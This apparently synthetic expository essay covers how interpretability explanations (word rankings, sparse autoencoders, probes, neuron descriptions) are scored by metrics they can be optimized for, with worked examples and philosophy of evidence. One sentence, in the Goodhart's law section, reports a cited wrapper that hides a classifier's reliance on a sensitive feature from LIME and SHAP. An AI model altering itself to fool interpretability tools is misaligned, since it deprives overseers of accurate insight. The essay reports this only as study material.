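# Interpretability explanations optimized for the metrics that judge them

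## How explanations of neural networks are produced and scored

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its explanations range from highlighted words in an input to paragraphs of English about a network's internal state. Researchers judge these explanations with metrics, which are numbers computed to show how good an explanation is. In many cases they also use a metric to find the explanation, by searching or training for the one that scores best. The score is then partly a product of that search or training, and how much researchers can still learn from it about the network is an open question.

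A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms the lists layer by layer, until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token or, in a classifier, for every possible label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes one method for reading the numbers in the middle, calls them activations. Anyone with access to the network can record every activation exactly, but working out what the activations mean is harder, because training adjusts the network until its outputs are right often enough without producing a description of how the network computes them.

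An explanation therefore cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call the evaluation of correctness "fundamentally ill-posed" because people want an explanation precisely when they do not know the network's reasoning. Yet correctness can matter a great deal. Zhou and Shah mention a skin cancer detector that may work by spotting surgery markers, a flaw that a correct explanation would expose. In the United States, lenders who turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring those reasons to match what the lender's model actually did.

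### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier papers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can become unfaithful without becoming less plausible. In it, an explanation describes system A faithfully and convinces its users. If a system B that decides in a different way replaces A and the explanation stays the same, the explanation is still as convincing but no longer faithful.

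Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better user performance cannot show this either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system produced its answer.

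Researchers measure faithfulness with proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The choice of proxy depends on the kind of explanation.

### Word rankings

A common way to explain a text classifier is to rank the words of an input by how much each contributed to the prediction, which is a form of feature attribution. The simplest method, occlusion, deletes one word at a time and records how much the prediction changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, and SHAP divides the credit among the words using a rule from game theory. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such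 method makes assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

To score a ranking, researchers usually erase words and watch the prediction. Removal deletes the top-ranked words and runs the network on the rest. Insertion starts from an empty text and puts words back, most important first. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted label for a text $x$ of $L$ words. For a ranking $e$, write $x_e^{-l}$ for the text without its $l$ top-ranked words and $x_e^{+l}$ for the text with only those $l$ words. Zhou and Shah average over every cut-off from 0 to $L$:

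$$\text{comprehensiveness}(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x_e^{-l})\right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x,e) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x_e^{+l})\right]$$

An explanation scores better when its comprehensiveness is higher, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction, and when its sufficiency is lower, because those words alone should produce nearly the same prediction as the full text.

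Suppose a network gives the review "great film" a probability of 0.9 of being positive. It also gives 0.9 to "great" alone, and 0.5 to both "film" and the empty text. With "great" ranked first, comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.27, and sufficiency is (0.4 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. Ranking "film" first swaps the two values. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so the sensible ranking, with "great" first, scores better on both.

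The two metrics come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The basic version of each metric removes or keeps one fixed set of words. For rankings, *ERASER* averages over five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so its figures are not directly comparable with averages over all cut-offs. It also reports scores for random rankings as a baseline, since scores depend on the network as well as on the explanation. On movie reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, against 0.058 for random rankings, and 0.093 for sufficiency, against 0.330. On a fact-checking dataset, rankings from the network's attention weights scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness, against 0.034 for random rankings, and both scored 0.122 for sufficiency.

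Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the confidence on the full text from the confidence on the kept words, so higher values are better. All sufficiency values below use DeYoung and colleagues' sign, whichever paper they come from, so lower values are better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Redundant wording can cause such a conflict. In "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", a sentence Zhou and Shah use to criticize a related metric, deleting "great" may change the prediction little because two other words of praise remain. An explanation that highlights only "great" would then score badly on comprehensiveness, but it could still score well on sufficiency if "great" is enough to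 support the prediction by itself. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to ambiguity in what an explanation claims. Highlighting a word may mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word is sufficient for the prediction. They treat faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behavior, which can be measured only after someone specifies what the explanation claims.

### Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

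A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into parts. The motivating idea, known as the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction. Only a few features are active at any moment. An SAE is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long list of mostly zero coefficients $z_j$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_j$:

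$$h \approx \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for fewer active directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest coefficients, which fixes the number of active directions directly. They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4.

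The usual quality score is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. The numerator is the reconstruction term of the training loss, so the score is a rescaled version of the error that the SAE was trained to reduce.

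The loss doesn't measure what a direction means or how the network later uses it. Korznikov and colleagues say the method assumes that good reconstruction and sparsity together will lead to the network's true features. Gao and colleagues give a limiting case in which this assumption fails. An infinitely large dictionary that uses one entry at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each, but it would have no structure worth studying. They conclude that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is not the end goal, and propose further tests of whether the features are useful. A person or a language model labels each direction later by inspecting the texts that activate it.

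### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the network on texts labelled positive or negative, records the activations, and fits the classifier to predict the label from them. Researchers usually score a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on texts not used to fit it.

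Gao and colleagues use a very small probe to test their SAEs. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, and for each task they fitted a one-input logistic classifier to every coefficient in the dictionary. They then recorded the lowest loss that any of them reached:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $y$ is the true label, 0 or 1, $z_i$ is the coefficient before the SAE sets the small ones to zero, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The minimum is taken over the classifier's two parameters, $w$ and $b$, and over the choice of coefficient $i$, so the reported number is the best result from the whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues say a major limitation of the test is that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

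Held-out accuracy guards against a probe that has only memorized its training examples. High accuracy shows that the property, or something correlated with it in the data, can be read from the activations. It does not show whether the network uses that information to produce its output.

### Text descriptions

Text explanations describe in ordinary language what some part of a network responds to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write them for neurons, the single units of a network, in the older model GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes how GPT-4 is given text passages together with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation. GPT-4 then simulates how a neuron fitting that explanation would activate, and the score measures how well the simulated activations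 match the real ones. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. It found that it could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the explanations to account for them.

A description can have a high simulation score and still be imprecise. Gao and colleagues recall a feature from that work that fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" scored well because the metric depended more on identifying where the feature fires than on avoiding false alarms.

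Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a whole activation at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with SAEs, noting that an English description replaces a learned dictionary whose entries need labels afterwards. The score is again explained variance, with $\hat{h}$ now rebuilt from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

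### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law usually says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, a wording that goes back to Strathern. Goodhart himself observed that, in monetary policy, statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

A faithfulness metric is a proxy for faithfulness. It may be a fair guide among explanations that weren't optimized for it, if the faithful ones tend to score higher. A search for the top score keeps anything that raises the score, whether or not it makes the explanation more faithful, and so can exploit quirks of the metric or the network. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) calls for every new metric to come with a statement of its "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score highly without improving the property the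 metric is meant to measure. Its worked example is a deletion score similar to comprehensiveness. A method could choose features whose removal leaves an unnatural input, and the network's confidence would fall because the input looks strange, even if the evidence for the prediction was elsewhere.

Zhou and Shah warn that an explanation may overfit to the metric it was optimized for and do worse on closely related metrics, or may exploit weaknesses of the network much as an adversarial attack does. Schuff and colleagues report that scores on a question-answering leaderboard became less informative about human ratings of quality the more they were used. Those scores mostly measured agreement with answers and evidence marked by people, so the finding bears on perceived quality more than on faithfulness.

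The law is a general warning and can't be used to predict how quickly a metric becomes unreliable. The damage depends on how hard the search optimizes the metric and how closely the metric tracked faithfulness to begin with. The extreme case is a metric-optimal explanation, which has the best attainable score on its target metric. Once an explanation has been optimized for a metric, further evidence for it has to come from an independent check, a test that uses information that was not used to optimize the explanation and could not simply be copied into it. Whether a check is independent depends on the claim being tested. For example, held-out texts are an independent check on whether a probe memorized its examples, but not on whether the network uses the property the probe detects.

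Optimizing an explanation of a fixed network differs from training or altering a network so that interpretability tools give favorable results. Hsia and colleagues cite one such alteration, a wrapper that hides a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

For each kind of explanation, the usual conclusion goes further than the number reported:

| Kind | What is optimized | What is reported as quality | What readers usually conclude |
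|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking | The method's own notion of importance or, in a direct search, the erasure metric itself | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | The top words drove the prediction |
| SAE dictionary | Squared reconstruction error plus sparsity | Explained variance at a given sparsity | The directions are the network's own features |
| Probe | Classification loss on labelled activations | Held-out accuracy | The network represents the property and uses it |
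| Text description | Simulation score, when descriptions are revised to raise it; for NLAs, reconstruction error | Match between simulated and real activations; for NLAs, explained variance | The text is a true account of what the neuron or activation represents |

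## Every metric defines an explanation that maximizes it

Researchers introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency to grade word rankings from other methods. But each formula takes only a text, a ranking and the network as input, so a computer can try many rankings and keep the one with the best score. Zhou and Shah call this property solvability. They ask why, if the score represents the quality of an explanation, anyone would use a method like LIME instead of searching for the best score directly.

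### The metric-optimal explanation

Take a metric $m$ for which higher values are better, reversing the sign of sufficiency so that it fits. For a text $x$ of $L$ words, an explanation $e$ is a list of $L$ importance values, one per word. In Zhou and Shah's definition, $e^*$ solves the metric on that text if no other explanation scores higher:

$$m(x,e^*)\ge m(x,e)\quad\text{for all } e\in\mathbb{R}^L$$

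Occlusion, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it alone, already gives the best explanation under two published metrics, so no search is necessary. One metric checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. The other, deletion rank correlation, is the rank correlation between the explanation's importance values and the drops in confidence when each word is deleted by itself.

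Occlusion uses these drops in confidence as its importance values, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible. It also ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the confidence most, which is the deletion most likely to change the label. With two labels, if any single deletion changes the label, this one does. With three or more labels, it might not. Deleting one word might lower confidence in the predicted label from 0.60 to 0.40 while two rivals stand at 0.30 each, so the label stays the same. Deleting another might lower it only to 0.45 while a single rival rises to 0.55, so the label changes.

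Anyone who judges explanations by either metric alone has no reason to use any method other than occlusion. Zhou and Shah consider the objection that these metrics are flawed because redundant wording can hide a word's importance. They therefore turn to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which involve deleting several words and are much more widely used.

### Beam search

Zhou and Shah combine the two metrics by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, so higher values are better. With the notation of the previous section, the difference is

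$$\Delta(x,e)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x_e^{+l})-f(x_e^{-l})\right]$$

The confidence on the full text appears in both metrics and cancels, so a ranking scores well if its top words alone produce high confidence and the remaining words produce low confidence.

The score depends only on how the explanation ranks the words, not on the size of their importance values. Zhou and Shah call such a metric value-agnostic. A text of $L$ words has $L!$ possible rankings, so trying them all would in principle find the best one. But the movie-review sentences in their experiments average 19 words, and a sentence of that length has about $1.2\times10^{17}$ rankings.

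The score is also additive. It is a sum with one term for each cut-off $l$, and that term depends only on the $l$ most important words. A half-finished ranking that names only the top few words therefore already has a partial score. Beam search uses these partial scores to drop poor rankings early:

1. Choose a beam size $B$, the number of half-finished rankings to keep, and start from a single empty ranking.
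2. Extend each ranking in the beam by every word it does not yet contain, placing the new word next in importance.
3. Compute the partial score of every extension and keep the $B$ best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings contain all the words, then return the one with the highest score.

With a beam size of 100, a 19-word sentence requires scoring fewer than 16,000 partial rankings. The search may miss the best ranking, because that ranking may begin with a word that scores poorly at first and so drop out of the beam.

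The search gives the words the values 1 to $L$, which are all positive, but some words count against the prediction, like "cursory" in "This movie is truly innovative although slightly cursory." Zhou and Shah therefore add a last step that subtracts the same constant from every value. They choose the constant so that the signs agree as well as possible with the effect of deleting each word alone. The score stays the same because the subtraction doesn't change the order of the words.

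For metrics without these properties, they suggest other kinds of search. Simulated annealing, a randomized search over orders, does not need partial scores. Gradient descent could handle metrics that depend on the importance values themselves, if the score changes smoothly with those values. For $\Delta$, beam search was enough to beat LIME, SHAP and occlusion in their experiments.

### A worked example

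Suppose a network classifies the text "great superb film" as positive. Its confidence depends on which words remain:

| Words kept | Confidence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| great | 0.88 |
| superb | 0.87 |
| film | 0.55 |
| great, superb | 0.90 |
| great, film | 0.94 |
| superb, film | 0.94 |
| great, superb, film | 0.95 |

Either word of praise is nearly enough by itself, and a second one adds little. Three words have only six orders, so every score fits in a small table:

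| Order, most important first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, film | 0.2150 | 0.1425 | 0.0725 |
| superb, great, film | 0.2150 | 0.1450 | 0.0700 |
| great, film, superb | 0.1350 | 0.1325 | 0.0025 |
| superb, film, great | 0.1325 | 0.1350 | −0.0025 |
| film, great, superb | 0.1450 | 0.2150 | −0.0700 |
| film, superb, great | 0.1425 | 0.2150 | −0.0725 |

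Beam search finds the best order here even with a beam size of 1. At the first cut-off, it subtracts the confidence on the other two words from the confidence on each single word. This gives 0.88 − 0.94 = −0.06 for "great", −0.07 for "superb" and −0.35 for "film", so it keeps "great". Adding "superb" next contributes 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, whereas adding "film" contributes 0.94 − 0.87 = 0.07. The terms for no words and for all three cancel, which leaves a total of 0.29. Dividing by four gives 0.0725.

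Occlusion produces a very different explanation. Deleting "film" lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.90, while deleting either "great" or "superb" lowers it only to 0.94 because the other word remains. Occlusion therefore assigns 0.05 to "film" and 0.01 to each word of praise. With "film" first, $\Delta$ is −0.07 or −0.0725, depending on how the tie is broken, the two lowest scores in the table.

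The result reverses on deletion rank correlation. Occlusion scores a perfect 1, while the order "great, superb, film", with importance values 3, 2 and 1, scores about −0.87. The remaining metric, whether deleting the top word changes the label, scores them equally because no single deletion brings the confidence below 0.90. For the same network and text, each explanation is the best possible by one metric and among the worst by another.

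### Exact optima for neuron descriptions

Descriptions of single neurons can also have a metric-optimal version, and for one kind an algorithm now finds it with a guarantee. In image networks, a compositional explanation describes a neuron by a logical formula such as "(table OR sink) AND white". The formula comes from a search over images in which people or another model have marked where each concept appears. Its score is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the places where the neuron is strongly active with the places that satisfy the formula:

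$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area where the neuron is active and the formula holds}}{\text{area where either is the case}}$$

Earlier work used beam search because trying every formula would take about $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations in a standard setting. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) replaces beam search with an exact method. Its algorithm computes upper and lower limits on the score that each unfinished formula could reach if more concepts were added. It discards a formula once the formula's upper limit falls below a score that another formula is certain to reach. The upper limit is never lower than the best score the formula could reach, so the algorithm cannot discard the best formula.

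This made it possible to count how often beam search missed the optimum. On a dataset with 1,198 concepts, many of them overlapping, beam search returned a different formula from the exact algorithm for 9 per cent of neurons in the network ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. Some of these formulas tied with the optimum, so beam search fell short of the best score for about 7, 23 and 28 per cent of neurons, respectively.

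The differences in score were small. Where the two methods disagreed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. A small gain in score can still change the meaning of an explanation. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" with a score of 0.036, while the optimum was "(white AND table) OR sink" with 0.040.

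The guarantee covers only formulas of limited length built from the concepts in the dataset, and the best of these may still be poor explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and the optimal formulas for the disputed DenseNet neurons have an average IoU barely above that threshold.

### From an explanation to a metric

The construction also works in reverse. Let $d(x)$ be the explanation that some method produces for the text $x$. Zhou and Shah define a metric that scores any explanation by how close it comes to that one:

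$$m(x,e)=-\lVert e-d(x)\rVert$$

The highest possible value is 0, and $d(x)$ reaches it, so every method is the best by at least one metric. Zhou and Shah call the two-way relation a definition-evaluation duality because any notion of importance can either define an explanation or evaluate one. They note that using LIME as a metric would look circular, since it would mean treating LIME's definition as the best, yet researchers routinely use comprehensiveness as a metric. They propose studying the notions themselves, whichever role they play.

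A metric based on distance from a method's own output may seem like a trick, but common methods also have more natural metrics that they win. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight of them, including LIME, a version of SHAP, occlusion and several methods based on gradients, all solve problems of the same form:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

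Here $g$ is a linear model that approximates the network $f$ near the input $x_0$. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ determines how the method alters the input, and $\ell$ measures the error of $g$ on each altered copy. The eight methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. Each is optimal for its own choice of $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$, so a comparison that uses one method's choice favors that method.

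Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be good for every choice of $\mathcal{Z}$ unless the network is as simple as the stand-in. Even the explanation of that kind with the smallest worst-case error over all inputs is off by some amount. However well an explanation fits one set of altered inputs, its worst error on some other set is at least that large. For example, every straight line is off from the curve $x^2$ by at least 0.5 somewhere between −1 and 1. The line that touches the curve at 0.5 stays within 0.01 of it between 0.4 and 0.6, but is off by 2.25 at −1.

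Shanklin and colleagues construct such a metric, a measure of faithfulness, for a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan denials. The procedure groups the applicant's data into factors such as credit history. It then divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors, and lists those with the largest shares in the denial notice. Shanklin and colleagues' metric ranks any two notices of equal length exactly as the procedure does. It replaces different sets of factors with the reference applicant's values and measures how well the change in score correlates with the proportion of the notice's factors among those replaced.

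The bank's notice automatically gets the top score on this metric, so the score cannot show that the procedure suits the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues instead look for the justification in the rules on what a notice must disclose and in the purposes of disclosure, such as deterring discrimination and showing applicants where they fell short.

Some systems openly use the same criterion to produce explanations and to judge them. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to produce small sets of inputs that suffice for the prediction, and evaluates those sets by sufficiency. It uses several versions of sufficiency, which differ in what replaces the missing inputs, and acknowledges that no single definition can fully capture a model's internal behavior.

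### Why an explainer can compute its own score

Researchers also optimize classifiers for accuracy and then report accuracy, and few people object. Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to the information each system can access. An examiner grades a classifier by comparing its prediction for $x$ with the true label $y$, which is privileged information because the classifier never received it for that example. Grading an explanation by comprehensiveness requires only the text, the explanation and the network's outputs. The explainer has the text and can run the network any number of times, so it can calculate its score before returning the explanation.

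The same is true of sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. Both receive as input the activation that the metric later compares with the reconstruction, so the metric scores them only against information they were given, even when the activations are outside the training data.

A probe can be tested more like an ordinary classifier, because the examiner can withhold the labels of the test texts. But those labels don't show whether the network uses the property. To test a claim about how the network works, the examiner would have to withhold the true mechanism, which is usually unknown. Zhou and Shah therefore also retrained networks on altered texts so that the networks had to rely on known words, but such tests cover only the mechanisms that researchers know how to induce.

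### When the metric defines the claim

Whether choosing an explanation by its score is circular depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose we claim only that the ranking "great, superb, film" has the highest $\Delta$ of the six orders when words are deleted from this text. The metric then defines the claim, and an exhaustive search proves it. Occlusion's claim that deleting "film" lowers the confidence more than deleting any other single word is also true. The rankings look contradictory only if we read both as answers to the vaguer question of which word matters most.

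La Rosa and Gilpin treat neuron descriptions this way when they call the optimal formula the ground truth that earlier algorithms approximate. The formula is the ground truth about how a neuron's activity overlaps with marked concepts, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the network uses the neuron to detect tables or sinks.

Many researchers want to make the stronger claim that an explanation is faithful to a process inside the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measures faithfulness by removing either the most important parts of the input or everything else, then counting how often the predicted label changes. This measurement, however, uses only the network's outputs.

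*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activations, layer by layer. In the worked example, one network might compute the eight confidences by detecting praise, discounting any repetition of it, and adding a little confidence when a noun is present. Another might look them up in a table. Any metric computed from those eight numbers gives the same ranking the same score for both networks, so it can't show which mechanism a network uses.

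Even an explanation that is faithful by construction can mislead if readers take it to claim more than the construction guarantees. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) discusses systems in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input.

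In one of their invented examples, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says its short length disappointed. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and classifies the review as negative for that reason, but it passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which reaches the same verdict. The predictor did see only that word, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the system based its verdict on the film's length.

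### Using the same evidence twice

If the claim is about mechanism, the score is evidence for it, and the search has already used that evidence to choose the explanation. Philosophers of science have long debated whether data that helped to construct a hypothesis can also support it. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, argues that they sometimes can. What matters is whether the hypothesis has passed a severe test, which requires two things:

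- the data fit the hypothesis
- the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

Using the same data to form a conclusion and to support it can be harmless. Suppose someone measures a desk, reads 150 centimeters off the tape, and concludes from that reading alone that the desk is about 150 centimeters long. The procedure was certain to produce a length that fitted the reading, but it was unlikely to produce a wrong one, because a 200-centimeter desk would have given a reading of about 200.

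Mayo contrasts this with a researcher who keeps collecting data until a 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. With normally distributed data, the interval is certain to exclude zero eventually, even if the true value is zero. The stated error rate of 5 per cent no longer holds, because the researcher chose the stopping point to get that result. Both procedures are certain to produce a hypothesis that fits, and Mayo judges each by how often that hypothesis would be false.

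Exhaustive search always finds the explanation with the highest score. Beam search can miss it, and comparison with exact optima gives a rough error rate of 7 to 28 per cent for the neurons that La Rosa and Gilpin examined. The error rate is unknown when the best-scoring explanation is used to support a claim about the network's mechanism. Every network, even one that looks up its answers in a table, has a best-scoring ranking for every text, so finding one is not evidence that the network works as claimed.

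Not all philosophers accept Mayo's standard. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) defends double use on Bayesian grounds. Its simplest example is a straight-line model with an unknown slope and intercept. Data that fit one line better than another raise the probability of that line relative to the other. Choosing the line and confirming it are then the same step, so double use is legitimate in this case.

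On the Bayesian view, a search is dangerous mainly because it considers many candidates. Suppose that one ranking in a thousand matches the network's mechanism, and that the matching ranking has a probability of 0.8 of scoring high, while each of the others has a probability of 0.1. A high score multiplies the odds that a ranking matches by 0.8/0.1 = 8, whether or not the ranking came from a search. If a researcher had other reasons to propose a ranking and gave it even odds, the high score raises its probability to 8/9, or about 0.89. A ranking with nothing else in its favor goes from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 8 to 999, a probability below 0.01.

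The factor of eight could also shrink under optimization. If quirks of the network let wrong rankings get top scores as easily as the right one, a top score multiplies the odds by about one and is essentially no evidence. Mayo would say this test is not severe, so the two accounts agree about this case even though they disagree about why double use matters.

Steele and Werndl discuss another distinction, taken from the philosopher John Worrall. When researchers use data to build a specific theory within a general framework they already accept, the data support the specific theory but not the framework. Similarly, a score can favor one ranking over another without supporting the assumption that deletion scores reveal mechanism. Steele and Werndl argue that in other cases the same data can also confirm the framework, if the data are more probable under it than under a rival. Scores cannot provide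 this kind of confirmation when the rival mechanisms predict the same scores, as the two networks in the worked example do.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo's account of severity neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. Mayo (2025) answers critics who deny that severity should matter to inference at all. These critics invoke the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data.

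### Whether the metric measures the right thing

A search can work perfectly and still optimize the wrong quantity. Researchers who design tests call this a construct validity problem, which *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a gap between what an evaluation appears to measure and what it really measures.

Shanklin and colleagues use this literature to separate three reasons why two faithfulness metrics may disagree. People may have different concepts of faithfulness, they may share a concept but attribute different claims to the explanation, or they may agree on the claim but use procedures that measure it with different errors. A more accurate procedure would resolve the disagreement only in the third case.

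In the worked example, both scores are exact, yet occlusion wins by one and loses by the other, so the disagreement is about the claim. Shanklin and colleagues say most such conflicts are of this kind. They cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for feature attributions and found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

Physics once had a similar problem with temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, describes how early thermometers agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had set the scale, but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To tell which was right, scientists needed to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but they could not measure that without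 a thermometer they already trusted. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (Cupples, 2018) finds the same circularity in measures of quality of life.

One response was to let each type of thermometer define its own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls the general view operationalism, which holds that the procedure for measuring a quantity shapes what the word for it means. Realists hold that a measurement estimates a property that exists independently of the procedure. Defining importance as $\Delta$ is a consistent operationalist choice. It becomes inconsistent if a researcher then presents the score as a discovery about the network's mechanism, because that is a realist claim.

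In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer while assuming very little about heat. He reasoned that thermometers of one type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers didn't. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made from different glass read 354 and 360.5. Air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340, so Regnault adopted them for high temperatures.

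The test could rule out a bad instrument, but passing it did not prove an instrument correct, because instruments of the same type might agree with each other and still differ from those of another type. The test is even weaker for explanations found by search. If a metric has a single best ranking, every exact search for it returns that ranking, so the searches will agree perfectly whatever the metric measures.

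### What held-out data can test

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing on held-out data. Many explanations would benefit from the same test, but researchers often skip it. LIME, for example, fits its linear model to a limited number of altered texts, so the explanation may reflect accidents of the sample. Han and colleagues know of no implementation that holds out some of those texts for testing. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) studies methods that fit many explanations to one shared sample, and bounds how much worse those explanations can be on unseen data.

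A researcher can run this kind of test even on a ranking for a single text. The score $\Delta$ uses only the texts produced by removing or keeping the top words in order. For a 19-word sentence, that means 38 of the 524,288 possible subsets of words. The researcher could check whether the words ranked important also have large effects in other subsets. A ranking that relies on the network's odd response to a few fragments would probably do badly.

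Such tests establish whether the score generalizes. In climate science, according to *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (2022), cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, preserves part of the intuition that the same data should not both tune and confirm a model. But the held-out part still goes through the same metric. Let $S$ be the score on the data used for fitting and $N$ the expected score on new data, and suppose that faithfulness has a true value $F$ on the same scale. The amount by which the score overstates faithfulness then has two parts:

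$$S-F=(S-N)+(N-F)$$

Held-out data reveal the size of $S-N$, and fitting to more data usually shrinks it. Neither helps with $N-F$, the error from measuring the wrong thing. For example, a water thermometer will read 26 in every new bath where a mercury thermometer reads 50, and repeating the comparison will not show which is right.

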